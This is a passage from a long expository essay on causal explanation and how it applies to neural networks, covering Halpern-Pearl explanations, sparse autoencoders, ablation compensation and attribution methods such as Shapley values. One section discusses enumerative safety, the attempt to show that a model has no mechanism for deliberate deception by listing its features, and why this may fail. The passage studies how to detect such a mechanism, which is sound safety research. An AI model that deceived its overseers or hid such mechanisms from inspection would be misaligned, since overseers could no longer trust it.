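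The same applies to the language model that chose B after reading a professor's opinion. A reader who knows that the model defers to professors, but has not seen the prompt, needs to learn that it contained a professor's opinion. The person who wrote the prompt already knows this and needs to learn that the model defers to professors. Someone who knows both facts needs no explanation.

The account works less well for a reader who is wrongly certain that the model ignores professors. In every situation this reader thinks possible, the professor's opinion has no effect, so mentioning it does not count as an explanation. Halpern and Pearl's definition could require the real situation to be among those the reader thinks possible, but it would then no longer cover misinformed readers, who may need an explanation most.

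The basic definition doesn't require an explanation to be true. If lightning might have started the fire, "lightning struck" can meet all four conditions even if the arsonists started it. Halpern and Pearl note that requiring truth is an easy addition, and anyone explaining an AI system's behaviour would need to make it.

### The two arsonists in full

Suppose first that either match is enough to start the fire, and that the listener knows that only arson could have caused it. The listener considers three contexts possible: the first arsonist acted alone, the second acted alone, or both acted. "The first arsonist dropped a match" is an explanation because it is a cause in every context where it is true, and the listener didn't already know it. The same goes for the second arsonist. Eiter and Lukasiewicz (2013) confirm in *Causes and Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach* that naming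 both violates the minimality condition.

If both matches are needed to start the fire, and only arson could have caused it, the listener can work out that both arsonists dropped matches. Each match is a cause, but there is no explanation, because the listener has nothing left to learn.

If lightning is also possible, the listener has to consider that one arsonist may have dropped a match that had no effect while lightning burned the forest. "The first arsonist dropped a match" could then be true without being a cause, so it is no longer an explanation, and the arson explanation has to name both arsonists.

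| | Either match is enough | Both matches are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Causes, original definition | Each match | Each match |
| Causes, 2015 definition | The two matches together | Each match |
| Explanations by arson, if only arson is possible | Either arsonist, named alone | None |
| Explanations by arson, if lightning is also possible | Either arsonist, named alone | Both arsonists, named together |

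These results seem right for a listener who only wants to know why the forest burned down. They suit a police officer less well when either match alone would have been enough, because an explanation that names one arsonist leaves out the other. The officer needs every true explanation, and the definition counts each as a separate answer.

### Partial explanations and their goodness

People often accept explanations that fail the second condition. If Victoria has a tan, "she went on holiday to the Canary Islands" seems a good explanation, but it might have been cloudy there and she might have used a tanning salon. Halpern and Pearl say that the only complete explanation is that she went to the Canary Islands and it was sunny. "Complete" here means that, in every context the listener thinks possible, the explanation is a cause if it is true.

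The holiday alone is a partial explanation. Its goodness is

Goodness = P(the explanation is a cause of the event | the explanation is true)

where the probabilities are the listener's after learning of the event. If the listener thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the islands were sunny, given the tan and the holiday, the goodness is 0.9. A complete explanation has a goodness of 1.

The following invented probabilities apply the measure to the fire in which both matches are needed.

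| What may have happened | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both arsonists dropped matches, and there was no lightning | 0.6 |
| Only the first dropped a match, and lightning burned the forest | 0.1 |
| Only the second dropped a match, and lightning burned the forest | 0.1 |
| Neither dropped a match, and lightning burned the forest | 0.2 |

"The first arsonist dropped a match" has a probability of 0.7 and a goodness of 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86. "Both arsonists dropped matches" has a goodness of 1, but its probability is 0.6. The added detail makes the explanation more complete but less likely to be true.

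Ranking explanations by goodness alone would place some unhelpful ones highly. If a listener thinks there is a tiny chance that the forest burned without oxygen, "there was oxygen" becomes a very good partial explanation. Halpern and Pearl therefore also measure explanatory power, which is the probability, judged before anyone learns of the event, that the explanation would cause it if true. Oxygen scores very low because it is nearly always present without a fire. A falling barometer has no power to explain rain, however well it predicts rain, because it never causes it. Halpern and Pearl give no rule for weighing power, goodness and probability against one another.

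Some events have no complete explanation because the missing cause is in the context. A television may lose its picture because of a faulty tube, or for reasons nobody has identified. If the modeller adds a variable for those unidentified reasons, the lost picture then has an explanation. Halpern and Pearl compare this to inventing gods to explain mysterious events, and to naming a cluster of symptoms so that the name can serve as a diagnosis. An explanation can therefore be complete by this definition and still tell the listener very little.

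### Contrastive versions

Miller extends these definitions to contrastive questions in *Contrastive Explanation*. A contrastive cause is a pair consisting of a fact that helped to cause the actual outcome and a different value of the same variable that would have helped to cause the foil. Suppose a program labels a picture as a bee rather than a fly, using this information:

| Label | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Wings |
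|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee | 6 | Yes | 5 | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | No | 5 | 2 |

The contrastive causes are the stinger (present rather than absent) and the wings (four rather than two). The legs and eyes are also causes of the label "bee", but they are not contrastive causes because a fly has the same number of each.

Miller requires a contrastive cause to be maximal, covering as much of the difference between two cases as possible, but a contrastive explanation to be minimal. As in the original account, the explainer can leave out anything the listener already knows. Unlike Lipton's condition, this separates the complete difference from what a particular person needs to hear about it.

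Miller also defines explanation separately for "rather than" questions, which compare an outcome with one that did not occur, and "but" questions, which compare two actual outcomes, such as "Why is this picture a bee but that one a fly?" If the two actual outcomes come from different versions of a program, the answer can cite a changed equation.

### Complete explanations of image classifications

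*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) applies the 2015 framework to programs that label pictures. Each pixel is a variable that can be visible or masked, and the outcome is whether the program still gives its original label. The paper's main definitions are as follows, where c is the program's confidence in that label for the whole picture.

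| Set of pixels | What it has to do |
|---|---|
| Sufficient | Produce the original label when all other pixels are masked |
| Necessary | Change the label when these pixels are masked and the others are visible |
| Complete | Both of the above |
| δ-complete | Both of the above, with a confidence of at least δ × c |
| 1-complete | Both of the above, with a confidence of exactly c |

The first three kinds of set must also be minimal. The formal definition of δ-completeness applies the confidence threshold to the set both as a sufficient and as a necessary explanation, but the algorithm checks the threshold only for the picture that shows the chosen pixels.

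A set of pixels that is sufficient for a label when the rest of the picture is masked may not be sufficient when other parts are visible. In one picture, a small set of pixels was enough for the label "ladybug", but revealing a few more changed the label to a kind of newt.

A picture of a washbasin shows how much the standards can differ. The program labelled the whole picture correctly with a confidence of 0.6. A very small set of pixels produced the same label, but with a confidence of only 0.04. A δ-complete set raised the confidence to about 0.76, and masking that set changed the label to "toilet seat". Bringing the confidence back down to 0.6 required adding "adjustment pixels", and the resulting 1-complete set covered 82 percent of the picture.

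Across three models and three image datasets, sufficient sets covered about 4 percent of an image on average, and 1-complete sets covered about 53 percent. Explaining the label took far fewer pixels than explaining the exact confidence. When Kelly and Chockler ranked the pixels with two other common tools, the 1-complete sets were similar in size, at 54 and 59 percent.

These percentages are approximate. The algorithm adds pixels in order of their estimated influence until the set passes the tests, so it may include unnecessary pixels. Masking also creates images unlike the models' training images, which can distort the results just as ablation can. Kelly and Chockler do not claim that their explanations are easier for people to understand than other kinds.

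### Finding every cause of a prediction

An exact method must find every minimal cause and prove that it has missed none. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) presents such a method for networks whose inputs are yes-or-no facts that may depend on one another.

In their example, a network gives a loan applicant a risk score of 0.66, and the bank treats any score of at least 0.5 as high risk. Changing the applicant's high expenses lowers the score to 0.41, so the expenses are a cause of the high-risk rating. Changing the negative cash flow alone is not enough, because the equations then give the applicant an unsecured exposure, which keeps the score high. If we also hold the exposure at its actual value, the score falls below 0.5, so the negative cash flow is a cause too. A test that changed only the cash flow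 would have missed it.

The algorithm calculates limits on the network's output for whole groups of possible changes, so it can discard a group without checking each member. It completed every test with up to 28 variables within 180 seconds, covering as many as 2.3 × 10¹³ combinations of a possible cause and a contingency. A third of its runs timed out at 30 variables, and all of them did at 34. Checking the combinations one by one stopped working beyond 20 variables.

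In 68.7 percent of the completed runs, the prediction had more than one minimal cause. Strobel and colleagues argue that people who audit or debug a network need all of them, since reporting only one can hide others that are independent of it. This is the same problem the police officer faced, and it makes a complete answer much longer than any one explanation.

They also studied a network that flags households receiving US food benefits so that their cases can be checked for errors made by officials. It used 20 facts about each household, ten of which followed from the other ten under the programme's rules. It flagged 11 distinct types of household, with a median of 23 minimal causes each.

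When the researchers ignored the rules and treated all 20 facts as independent, the median rose to 50. They then checked the resulting 1,118 causes against the rules and found that 14.9 percent were spurious, because the proposed change no longer altered the prediction once the dependent facts had changed too. Another 14.8 percent exactly matched a true minimal cause. The remaining 70 percent or so altered the prediction but included more than necessary.

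The figure of 14.9 percent comes from one network and a simplified version of the rules. In the researchers' artificial test cases, only 5 percent of such causes were spurious. In both settings, the more common fault was to include too much. Ignoring how the inputs are related can therefore make a list of causes look more complete.

### The cost of completeness

The search takes a lot of computation because each variable can play three roles. It can be part of the proposed cause, the contingency can hold it at its actual value, or it can follow its usual equation. With n variables, there are up to 3ⁿ combinations.

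| Variables | Combinations |
|---|---|
| 10 | 59,049 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion |
| 28 | 2.3 × 10¹³ |
| 100 | 5 × 10⁴⁷ |

Better algorithms can avoid most of these combinations, but nobody has found one that is fast in every case. Eiter and Lukasiewicz report that identifying causes and explanations under the original definitions falls into classes of problem at least as hard as NP, for which no generally fast method is known. They prove that the task is manageable for some simple structures, such as tree-shaped causal graphs in which each variable has few direct causes. Kelly and Chockler prove that their kinds of explanation are also hard to compute exactly, so they use approximations.

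Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, reduce the computation needed by explaining one input at a time. In the networks they study, each internal unit outputs either zero or a positive number. Inputs that produce the same pattern of zero and non-zero units form a region, within which the network computes a linear function. A network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ regions, so listing them all is generally infeasible even for small networks. Woods and colleagues instead find the region that contains the input, add the conditions under which the network makes the same decision there, and delete any condition that the others imply. They call the result a "minimally complete" explanation.

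The conditions are exact and guarantee the decision, but they may not be minimal in Halpern and Pearl's sense. An input can cross into a neighbouring region without changing the decision, so some conditions may describe how the network calculated the decision but make no difference to it.

In tests by Strobel and colleagues, their algorithm's running time depended more on the number of variables than on the size of the network. Increasing the network from 96 to 8,160 internal units hardly affected the running time when the number of input variables stayed at ten. But a researcher who wants to find the causes inside a network has to treat its parts as variables. With 100 attention heads, there would be 5 × 10⁴⁷ combinations, even if each head could only be on or off. Activations can take a continuous range of values, so the exact search would no longer have a finite list of combinations to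 check.

Causes in the prompt are easier to find, because changing one word doesn't change the others, so holding the others fixed as a contingency makes no difference. The number of versions to test falls to 2ⁿ for n variables, which is still about 10³⁰ for a prompt of 100 words. If the variables are ten sentences, there are only 1,024 versions, and a researcher could run them all and list every minimal cause of the answer. The list would be complete for those variables, but it would not show which part of a sentence the model responded to.

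## Why the causes inside a trained network are hard to list

A neural network's weights, input and arithmetic are all on record, which is true of very few things scientists try to explain. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, point out that researchers know the network's causal model with complete certainty, can read every variable and can intervene as often as they like. Anyone with the weights can run a prompt and save every number in the calculation.

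*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) calls this record the "straightforward explanation" of an output. The paper counts it as a valid explanation, because it describes real causes and makes claims that could turn out false, but not as a good one, because it is very complex and treats every input separately. The record also meets Mill's standard but, like the list of sufficient conditions in the professor example, it doesn't show what the answer depended on.

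### Whether complexity prevents explanation

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that people have so far understood only systems they could describe compactly. Three rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe without losing. Nobody knows how many rules Go would need, and any short list leaves out many that would still improve a player's game. Lillicrap and Kording expect networks with human-like abilities to resemble Go, because much of what people know consists of separate facts. For example, balloons are often red and often held by children or clowns, and no general principle implies this.

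They recommend explaining a network by its architecture, training objective and learning rule, which fit on a few pages. This would help explain how the network acquired its abilities, but not why it gave a particular answer. Their argument is also about describing a whole ability. Explaining one output may take much less, just as a Go teacher can explain that a move saved a group of stones without knowing every rule of good play. Not every account of explanation requires brevity. By Hempel's standard, an argument with a billion premises is complete if it implies the fact to be explained.

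*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) presents a more hopeful view, the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism". This conjecture, which underlies much research on networks' internal mechanisms, holds that people can understand the algorithms that let networks generalise. Some support comes from "grokking", in which a network appears only to memorise its training data for a long time, then abruptly starts to handle new examples well. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the network usually becomes simpler when this happens. Large networks can also have simple activity. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes a simulated network of 5,000 neurons whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions.

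Both sides could be right, because the optimistic principle covers general algorithms, while a network may have to store facts about balloons one by one. Explanations may also be hard to compute. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that, under standard assumptions, certain questions about a model's decisions are computationally harder to answer for neural networks than for one type of decision diagram. But an explanation that is hard to compute may still be short.

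### No given units

Lewis's problem of deciding what counts as one cause is especially hard inside a network. Single weights have no obvious meaning, and neurons, the individual units inside a feed-forward block, often respond to several unrelated things. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers, but acknowledged that layers were probably too coarse to capture everything relevant.

The choice of units can lead to explanations that conflict. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) searched tiny networks for circuits, which are subsets of a network's parts that researchers propose as the mechanism of a behaviour. It found many circuits that reproduced the same behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of each circuit. These are rival explanations, unlike the professor's sentence and the attention heads that carry the opinion, because they attribute one behaviour to different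 algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The result shows that strict causal tests can leave such conflicts unresolved, but not how often they do so in large models.

### Superposition

One reason that neurons make poor units is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions. A feature here is a direction in the network's activity that stands for something recognisable, such as a colour or a person. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to compress a list of features x into fewer numbers and then recover it:

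x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W compresses the list of features, Wᵀ reconstructs each one, b is an adjustable offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A network with two dimensions stored only the two most important features when several were often active together, but it could store five when each was rarely active.

This is possible if, for example, the five features are directions in a plane, spaced 72 degrees apart like the points of a star. Activating one feature then also produces a reading of about 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Adding an offset of −0.31 and then applying the ReLU sets these false readings to zero.

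| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1 is active: reading | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| After the offset and ReLU | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 are active: reading | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| After the offset and ReLU | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When features 1 and 3 are active together, the network detects neither and wrongly detects feature 2. Such mistakes matter little if the two features almost never occur together, so packing in extra features is worthwhile when features are rare.

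Under superposition, ablating one neuron can disturb many features at once, and the number of neurons doesn't limit the number of features. Many features of language are very rare. Elhage and colleagues give the example of people with a modest public presence. Language models contain information about them even though their names probably make up less than one in a million tokens. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is unclear how far their results apply to real networks.

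### How many features there are

Researchers try to undo superposition with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds a model's activations from a dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. They choose the size of the dictionary before training the autoencoder, so the number of entries is not a finding about the model.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested whether the dictionaries learned by sparse autoencoders contain a unique and complete set of indivisible features. They compared dictionaries for GPT-2 ranging from 768 to 98,304 entries. Adding certain entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one improved its reconstructions, so the smaller one had been missing information. But many entries in the larger dictionaries were combinations of other features. An entry for Einstein combined "scientist",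 "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

Some dictionary entries stand for combinations because the training rewards using few entries at a time. A dictionary with separate entries for three colours and three shapes needs two entries to describe a blue square, while a dictionary that lists all nine combinations needs only one. If the Einstein entry affects an answer, a researcher could therefore count it as one cause or several.

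Even dictionaries of the same size can contain different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of about 131,000 entries on part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The dictionaries shared only 30 percent of their features.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that indivisible features exist. They prove that if activations are sparse sums of such features, increasingly large dictionaries should recover more of them, starting with the most common. In tests on two models that turn texts into lists of numbers, about 70 percent of the features in dictionaries of about 4,000 entries also appeared in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. This is good evidence that some features are more than accidents of the method. But Peng and colleagues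 say that the true number of features is unknown and probably very large, so researchers can't use the theory to determine when a list is complete.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial reconciliation. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 entries on GPT-2 from different random starts, and found that a feature had on average about a 75 percent chance of reappearing in another dictionary. Many features reappeared nearly every time, and a smaller group almost never did. The unstable features had little individual effect on the model's predictions and often responded to fragments of words or punctuation. Together, however, they spanned much the same region of the network's activity each time, though each dictionary divided it differently. Researchers may therefore agree on which region affected an answer but disagree about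 how many causes it contains.

### Compensation after ablation

Suppose a part of a network adds 2.0 to the score of the model's answer. When researchers ablate it, later parts add 1.4 more than before, so the score falls by only 0.6. The ablation makes the part look less than a third as important as it was.

McGrath and colleagues found compensation of about this size when they tested a language model with 7 billion parameters on factual prompts. They compared each layer's direct contribution to the leading token's score with the total effect of ablating that layer. When they ablated a middle layer, changes in later layers made up for about 70 percent of the lost score. Part of this came from a later attention layer contributing more than before, which they named the Hydra effect. The rest came from feed-forward blocks that normally lower the leading token's score but lowered it less after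 the ablation. An earlier hypothesis was that dropout, a training method that disables random parts of a network, causes this compensation, but this model had been trained without it.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied the attention heads that help GPT-2 pick the right name in sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. Removing the three main heads changed the correct name's lead by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant part in every test of single parts on the intact network. Their method therefore measures how much the effect of ablating each head grows once the main heads are gone:

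Growth = effect of ablating the head with the main heads removed − effect with them present

This method scored 0.94 at ranking the known backups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact network scored 0.67. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40. The method works only if someone already knows which main parts to remove.

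Whether an explanation should mention a dormant backup depends on what is being explained. If the backup did nothing on this occasion, it didn't help produce this answer, so an explanation of the answer can leave it out. But an explanation of why the model reliably picks the right name, even when parts of it fail, needs to include the backup.

Some apparent backups may not be dormant at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many of them are counterweights, which oppose the main signal all the time. Weakening the signal weakens the opposition too, and this looks like a repair. They changed the main signal in steps and measured each later part's contribution E to the right answer:

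E = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal (1 in the normal run, 0 when the signal is absent and −1 when it is reversed), "own" is what the part contributes without the signal, and γ is how strongly the part responds to the signal. A part with a negative γ acts as a counterweight to the signal. For example, if own is 0.5 and γ is −2, the part contributes −1.5 in the normal run and 0.5 when the signal is absent.

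Across four models that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 later parts responded to the signal this way, and 52 of them were counterweights. The researchers had selected parts connected with words for truth and falsity, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere. They also tested the heads that choose names in GPT-2, and seven of the ten they could reach behaved as counterweights. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, an explanation that omits these parts leaves out causes that were active on the original run and that belong, in Humphreys's terms, in the "despite" clause.

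Parts of a network also often oppose each other when nothing has been ablated. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of the seven model families they studied, layers partly reverse what the previous layer added. When the researchers doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. A list of what each layer added would therefore include material that the next layer removed.

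### Interactions and missed causes

If removing two parts together does more or less damage than the sum of their separate effects, the parts interact. The size of the interaction is

I(A, B) = effect(A and B) − effect(A) − effect(B)

Suppose removing either of two heads alone lowers a score by 0.1, while removing both lowers it by 2.0. The separate effects add up to only 0.2, so the interaction accounts for the other 1.8, and nobody could predict it from the separate tests. In the GPT-2 example, removing the main heads together with their backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

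The smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, which makes 487,344 possible groups, just counting groups of three. Gong and colleagues' method avoids testing each group by using a single comparison to measure the combined effect of all interactions between one head and a set of removed heads. But it doesn't show which heads in the set were responsible.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that testing one part at a time will miss causes in predictable ways. Such tests can miss backups and overdetermining causes, such as the two arsonists' matches. Dependence also doesn't always pass along a chain. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, an early part of a network can strongly affect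 a later part that matters to the answer, yet have little effect on the answer itself.

An earlier study of Pythia-70M, a small model, had found a feature that helps to continue numbered lists, but had not shown how the network computed it. Mueller looked for the causes of that feature instead of the causes of the answer, and found features earlier in the network that detected individual numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. Mueller also found features for citations, which may have reflected the particular texts in the test. Including every local cause of this kind would make the explanation too long to use, but including only the parts that affect the answer would leave gaps in the causal history.

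Mueller argues that if researchers accept missing a few causes to keep the search manageable, the omissions could be biased, because networks may be more likely to store some kinds of information redundantly. He recommends activating normally inactive parts as well as ablating active ones, and using more varied data. His warning about overdetermination is less certain. As of 2024, he knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and he noted that causes in networks often add up, so each has a measurable effect.

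### Many small influences

Even when the units are agreed and the causes don't interact, anyone listing the causes must decide where to stop. Sometimes a few parts account for much of a behaviour. In the experiments by Ahmad and colleagues, changing one or two neurons to the values they had for an opposite statement removed 53 to 57 percent of a model's preference for the right verdict. But the rest was spread over other parts. Patrawala and colleagues divided one layer's contribution into 4,096 directions and found that the top fifty accounted for only a little over 15 percent of its variance. With a different set of directions, the top fifty might have accounted for more.

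Suppose 10,000 influences all favour an answer, and their sizes shrink in proportion to 1/rank, so the second is half as large as the first and the third is a third as large. The share that belongs to the top k is

Share(k) = (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10,000)

The table compares this pattern with one in which each influence is half the size of the one before, using illustrative values rather than measurements.

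| Influences included | Sizes shrink as 1/rank | Each is half the one before |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 30% | 99.9% |
| Top 100 | 53% | Nearly 100% |
| Top 1,000 | 76% | Nearly 100% |

If each influence is half the size of the one before, there is an obvious place to stop listing them. If their sizes instead shrink as 1/rank, reaching 90 percent of the total takes about 3,760 influences, and the sizes don't drop sharply anywhere after the first few. Mueller points out that researchers usually choose an arbitrary threshold and treat everything below it as if it were not a cause.

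Looking for difference-makers doesn't always solve this. In the invented example, the professor's opinion pushed B's score up by 1.8 and left it 0.3 ahead of A. Suppose this push was the sum of 10,000 influences, each proportional to 1/rank. The largest would supply only about 0.18, so removing any one of them would leave B ahead. Removing the three largest would put A back ahead, but so would removing the 9,000 smallest, which together supply about 0.42. Strevens's procedure would therefore give different explanations depending on which influences the researcher removed first.

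### Claims that a model will never do something

To show that a model has no mechanism for deception, researchers would have to rule out every place where one might be. Elhage and colleagues therefore see a complete list of a network's features as a promising tool for supporting claims such as "this model will never deliberately deceive". Such a list might also reveal dangers nobody had thought to look for. The proposal to examine every feature for danger is known as enumerative safety.

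If Peng and colleagues are right, dictionaries recover the most common features first as they grow, so the features still missing will tend to be rare. These could include a mechanism that acts only on one unusual kind of prompt. We could safely leave that mechanism out when explaining an ordinary answer, but not when guaranteeing something about every answer.

Even a full list of features might not show whether a model is safe. *Toy Models of Superposition* notes that a model may need to represent deception just to understand the world, so a safe model could well have a feature for it. A more useful claim would be that no such feature takes part in certain circuits, which requires knowing the connections as well as the features. *Critiques of Interpretability* objects that risk often comes from high-level behaviour, which a search for dangerous individual features can miss. *the strong feature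 hypothesis could be wrong* argues that this strategy relies on strong assumptions about features that are probably untrue, though weaker versions may hold.

In principle, researchers could, without listing any features, prove that no prompt leads to a forbidden output by using limits on the output like those that Strobel and colleagues calculated. But those searches began to time out at 30 yes-or-no inputs, which have only about a billion combinations. A prompt of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷.

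## Attributions that add up to the output

A network may have too many internal causes to list, but researchers can still divide its output among its inputs. An attribution assigns each input a number, its share in the output. Many attribution methods make the shares add up to a fixed total, a property called completeness or, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) notes, efficiency:

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

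Here f(x) is the model's output for the input x, aᵢ is the share attributed to the i-th part of that input, and x′ is the baseline, a second input used for comparison. For images, the baseline is often a black image.

Completeness in this sense requires only that the attributions add up to the right total, so a method that always gave the whole total to the first input would satisfy it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) call it a sanity check in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and consider it desirable when people use the output as a number, such as an estimated insurance premium.

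### Integrated gradients and Shapley values

The gradient of the output with respect to an input measures how fast the output changes as that input changes slightly. It is a poor guide to the total. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output is higher than it was at x = 0. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore average the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input. Their method is called integrated gradients:

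IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

The number α marks a position on the line, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The term ∂f/∂xᵢ is the gradient with respect to input i, and the integral averages it over the line. The shares add up correctly because summing the rates of change along a path gives the total change.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used it in their SHAP method for explaining predictions. To calculate it, we switch the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, note how much each switch changes the output, and average over every possible order:

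φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i. |S| is the size of S, n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the change from the baseline output when only the inputs in S have their actual values. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. In any one order, the inputs' changes add up to f(x) − f(x′), so their averages over all orders do too.

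Two complete methods can give different attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model whose output is the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an actual input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to the first input, while the Shapley value attributes 1/2 to each input. The researchers say that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

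### The baseline as a foil

Because the shares add up to f(x) − f(x′), they give a contrastive explanation of why the model output f(x) rather than f(x′), with the baseline as the foil. With either method, an input that has the same value in x and x′ gets a share of zero. If the baseline is a black picture, the black pixels in a photograph of a black cat get no credit, even if the model relied on them.

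*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) shows how much the foil matters. In one example, a model gave a rejected loan applicant a risk score of 0.28. When the applicant was compared with all applications, the shares for credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio rounded to zero. When the applicant was compared with accepted applications only, the shares were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Someone who saw only the first set of numbers might conclude that income played no part in the rejection.

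SHAP usually compares the model's output for one input with its average output over many others. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that this average may not be the output for any real case, which makes it an odd basis for comparison. Averaging can also hide an influence. Merrick and Taly explained a prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in a particular hour. The time of day had an average share of only 3 rentals because its positive and negative shares cancelled out, but it had the largest share, ignoring signs, in more than 60 percent of the comparisons with individual hours.

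Attributions can add up to the right total even when part of it goes to an input the model never uses. Merrick and Taly describe a hiring model that recommends every man and ignores how well applicants can lift. In their invented data, all the good lifters are men. SHAP's original definition fills in missing inputs with values that are typical given the known ones, so knowing that someone lifts well raises the expected score. For a man who lifts well, it gives sex and lifting ability equal shares of 0.05. These add up to the required 0.10, but a reader couldn't tell from them that the model selects on sex alone.

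### Equal shares, different dependence

Even with an agreed baseline and no irrelevant inputs, the shares may not show what the output depended on. For example, suppose two models each have two inputs, a baseline of (0, 0) and an actual input of (1, 1). In the first, f = x₁x₂, so both inputs are needed. In the second, f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, so either is enough. The two versions of the arsonists' fire have the same structure. Both outputs go from 0 to 1, so the shares in each model must add up to 1.

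For integrated gradients, both inputs equal α at each point on the line. The gradient for x₁ is α in the first model and 1 − α in the second, and both average 1/2. For the Shapley value, switching on x₁ in the first model adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second. The reverse is true in the second model, so the average is 1/2 in both.

| | Both needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each input, integrated gradients | 1/2 | 1/2 |
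| Share of each input, Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Output with both inputs | 1 | 1 |
| Output after removing one input | 0 | 1 |

Removing one input reduces the first model's output from 1 to 0 and leaves the second model's output unchanged, but the two models get identical attributions. The effects of removing each input separately add up to 2 in the first model and 0 in the second. Neither sum matches the total of 1, because the inputs interact. A complete method has to divide the interaction between the inputs somehow, and dividing it equally hides the difference between the models.

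A share of zero is no more reliable. If f = x₁ − 2x₁x₂, with the same baseline and input, both methods give x₁ a share of 0 and x₂ a share of −1. Yet removing x₁ changes the output from −1 to 0. Adding x₁ raises the output when x₂ is absent and lowers it by the same amount when x₂ is present, so the two effects average to zero.

Kumar and colleagues make a similar objection with a beetle whose wings grow long at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. They argue that people would cite the temperature, which is necessary, and that splitting the credit among all three factors obscures this. The objection is a little too strong. If the beetle has both mutations, the Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation, so the temperature still comes first. But we can't tell from a share of 1/6 that the wings would still grow long if one mutation were removed.

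### Dividing responsibility among causes

This difficulty is older than machine learning. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), Lewontin argues that if the causes of an individual event interact, nobody can meaningfully say how much each contributed. When two bricklayers build a wall together, we can count how many bricks each of them laid. When one man does all the laying and his partner only prepares the mortar, comparing the volume of brick with the volume of mortar would not show who contributed more. It makes just as little sense to ask how many inches of a man's height come from his genes.

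Biologists often ask instead how much of the variation in a population is associated with differences in genes and how much with differences in environment. Lewontin objects that this replaces the original question with one whose answer depends on which genes and environments happen to be common. If every plant in a field gets the same fertiliser, the fertiliser accounts for none of the variation in height, however short the plants would have been without it. SHAP makes a similar substitution when it divides up the difference between an output and an average. Elliott Sober also argued in a 1988 article on apportioning causal responsibility that such shares make sense only for some kinds of joint cause.

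The Shapley value is a good way to divide a bill, because somebody has to pay every part of the cost and it offers a fair rule where there is no natural one. Integrated gradients also match an existing method of cost sharing. But causes don't have to divide up a fixed total. Two causes may each have been enough for the whole effect, or each may have been necessary for it. Philosophers who write about moral responsibility use the term "pie fallacy" for the assumption that blame is a fixed total to be divided.

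### The impossibility theorem

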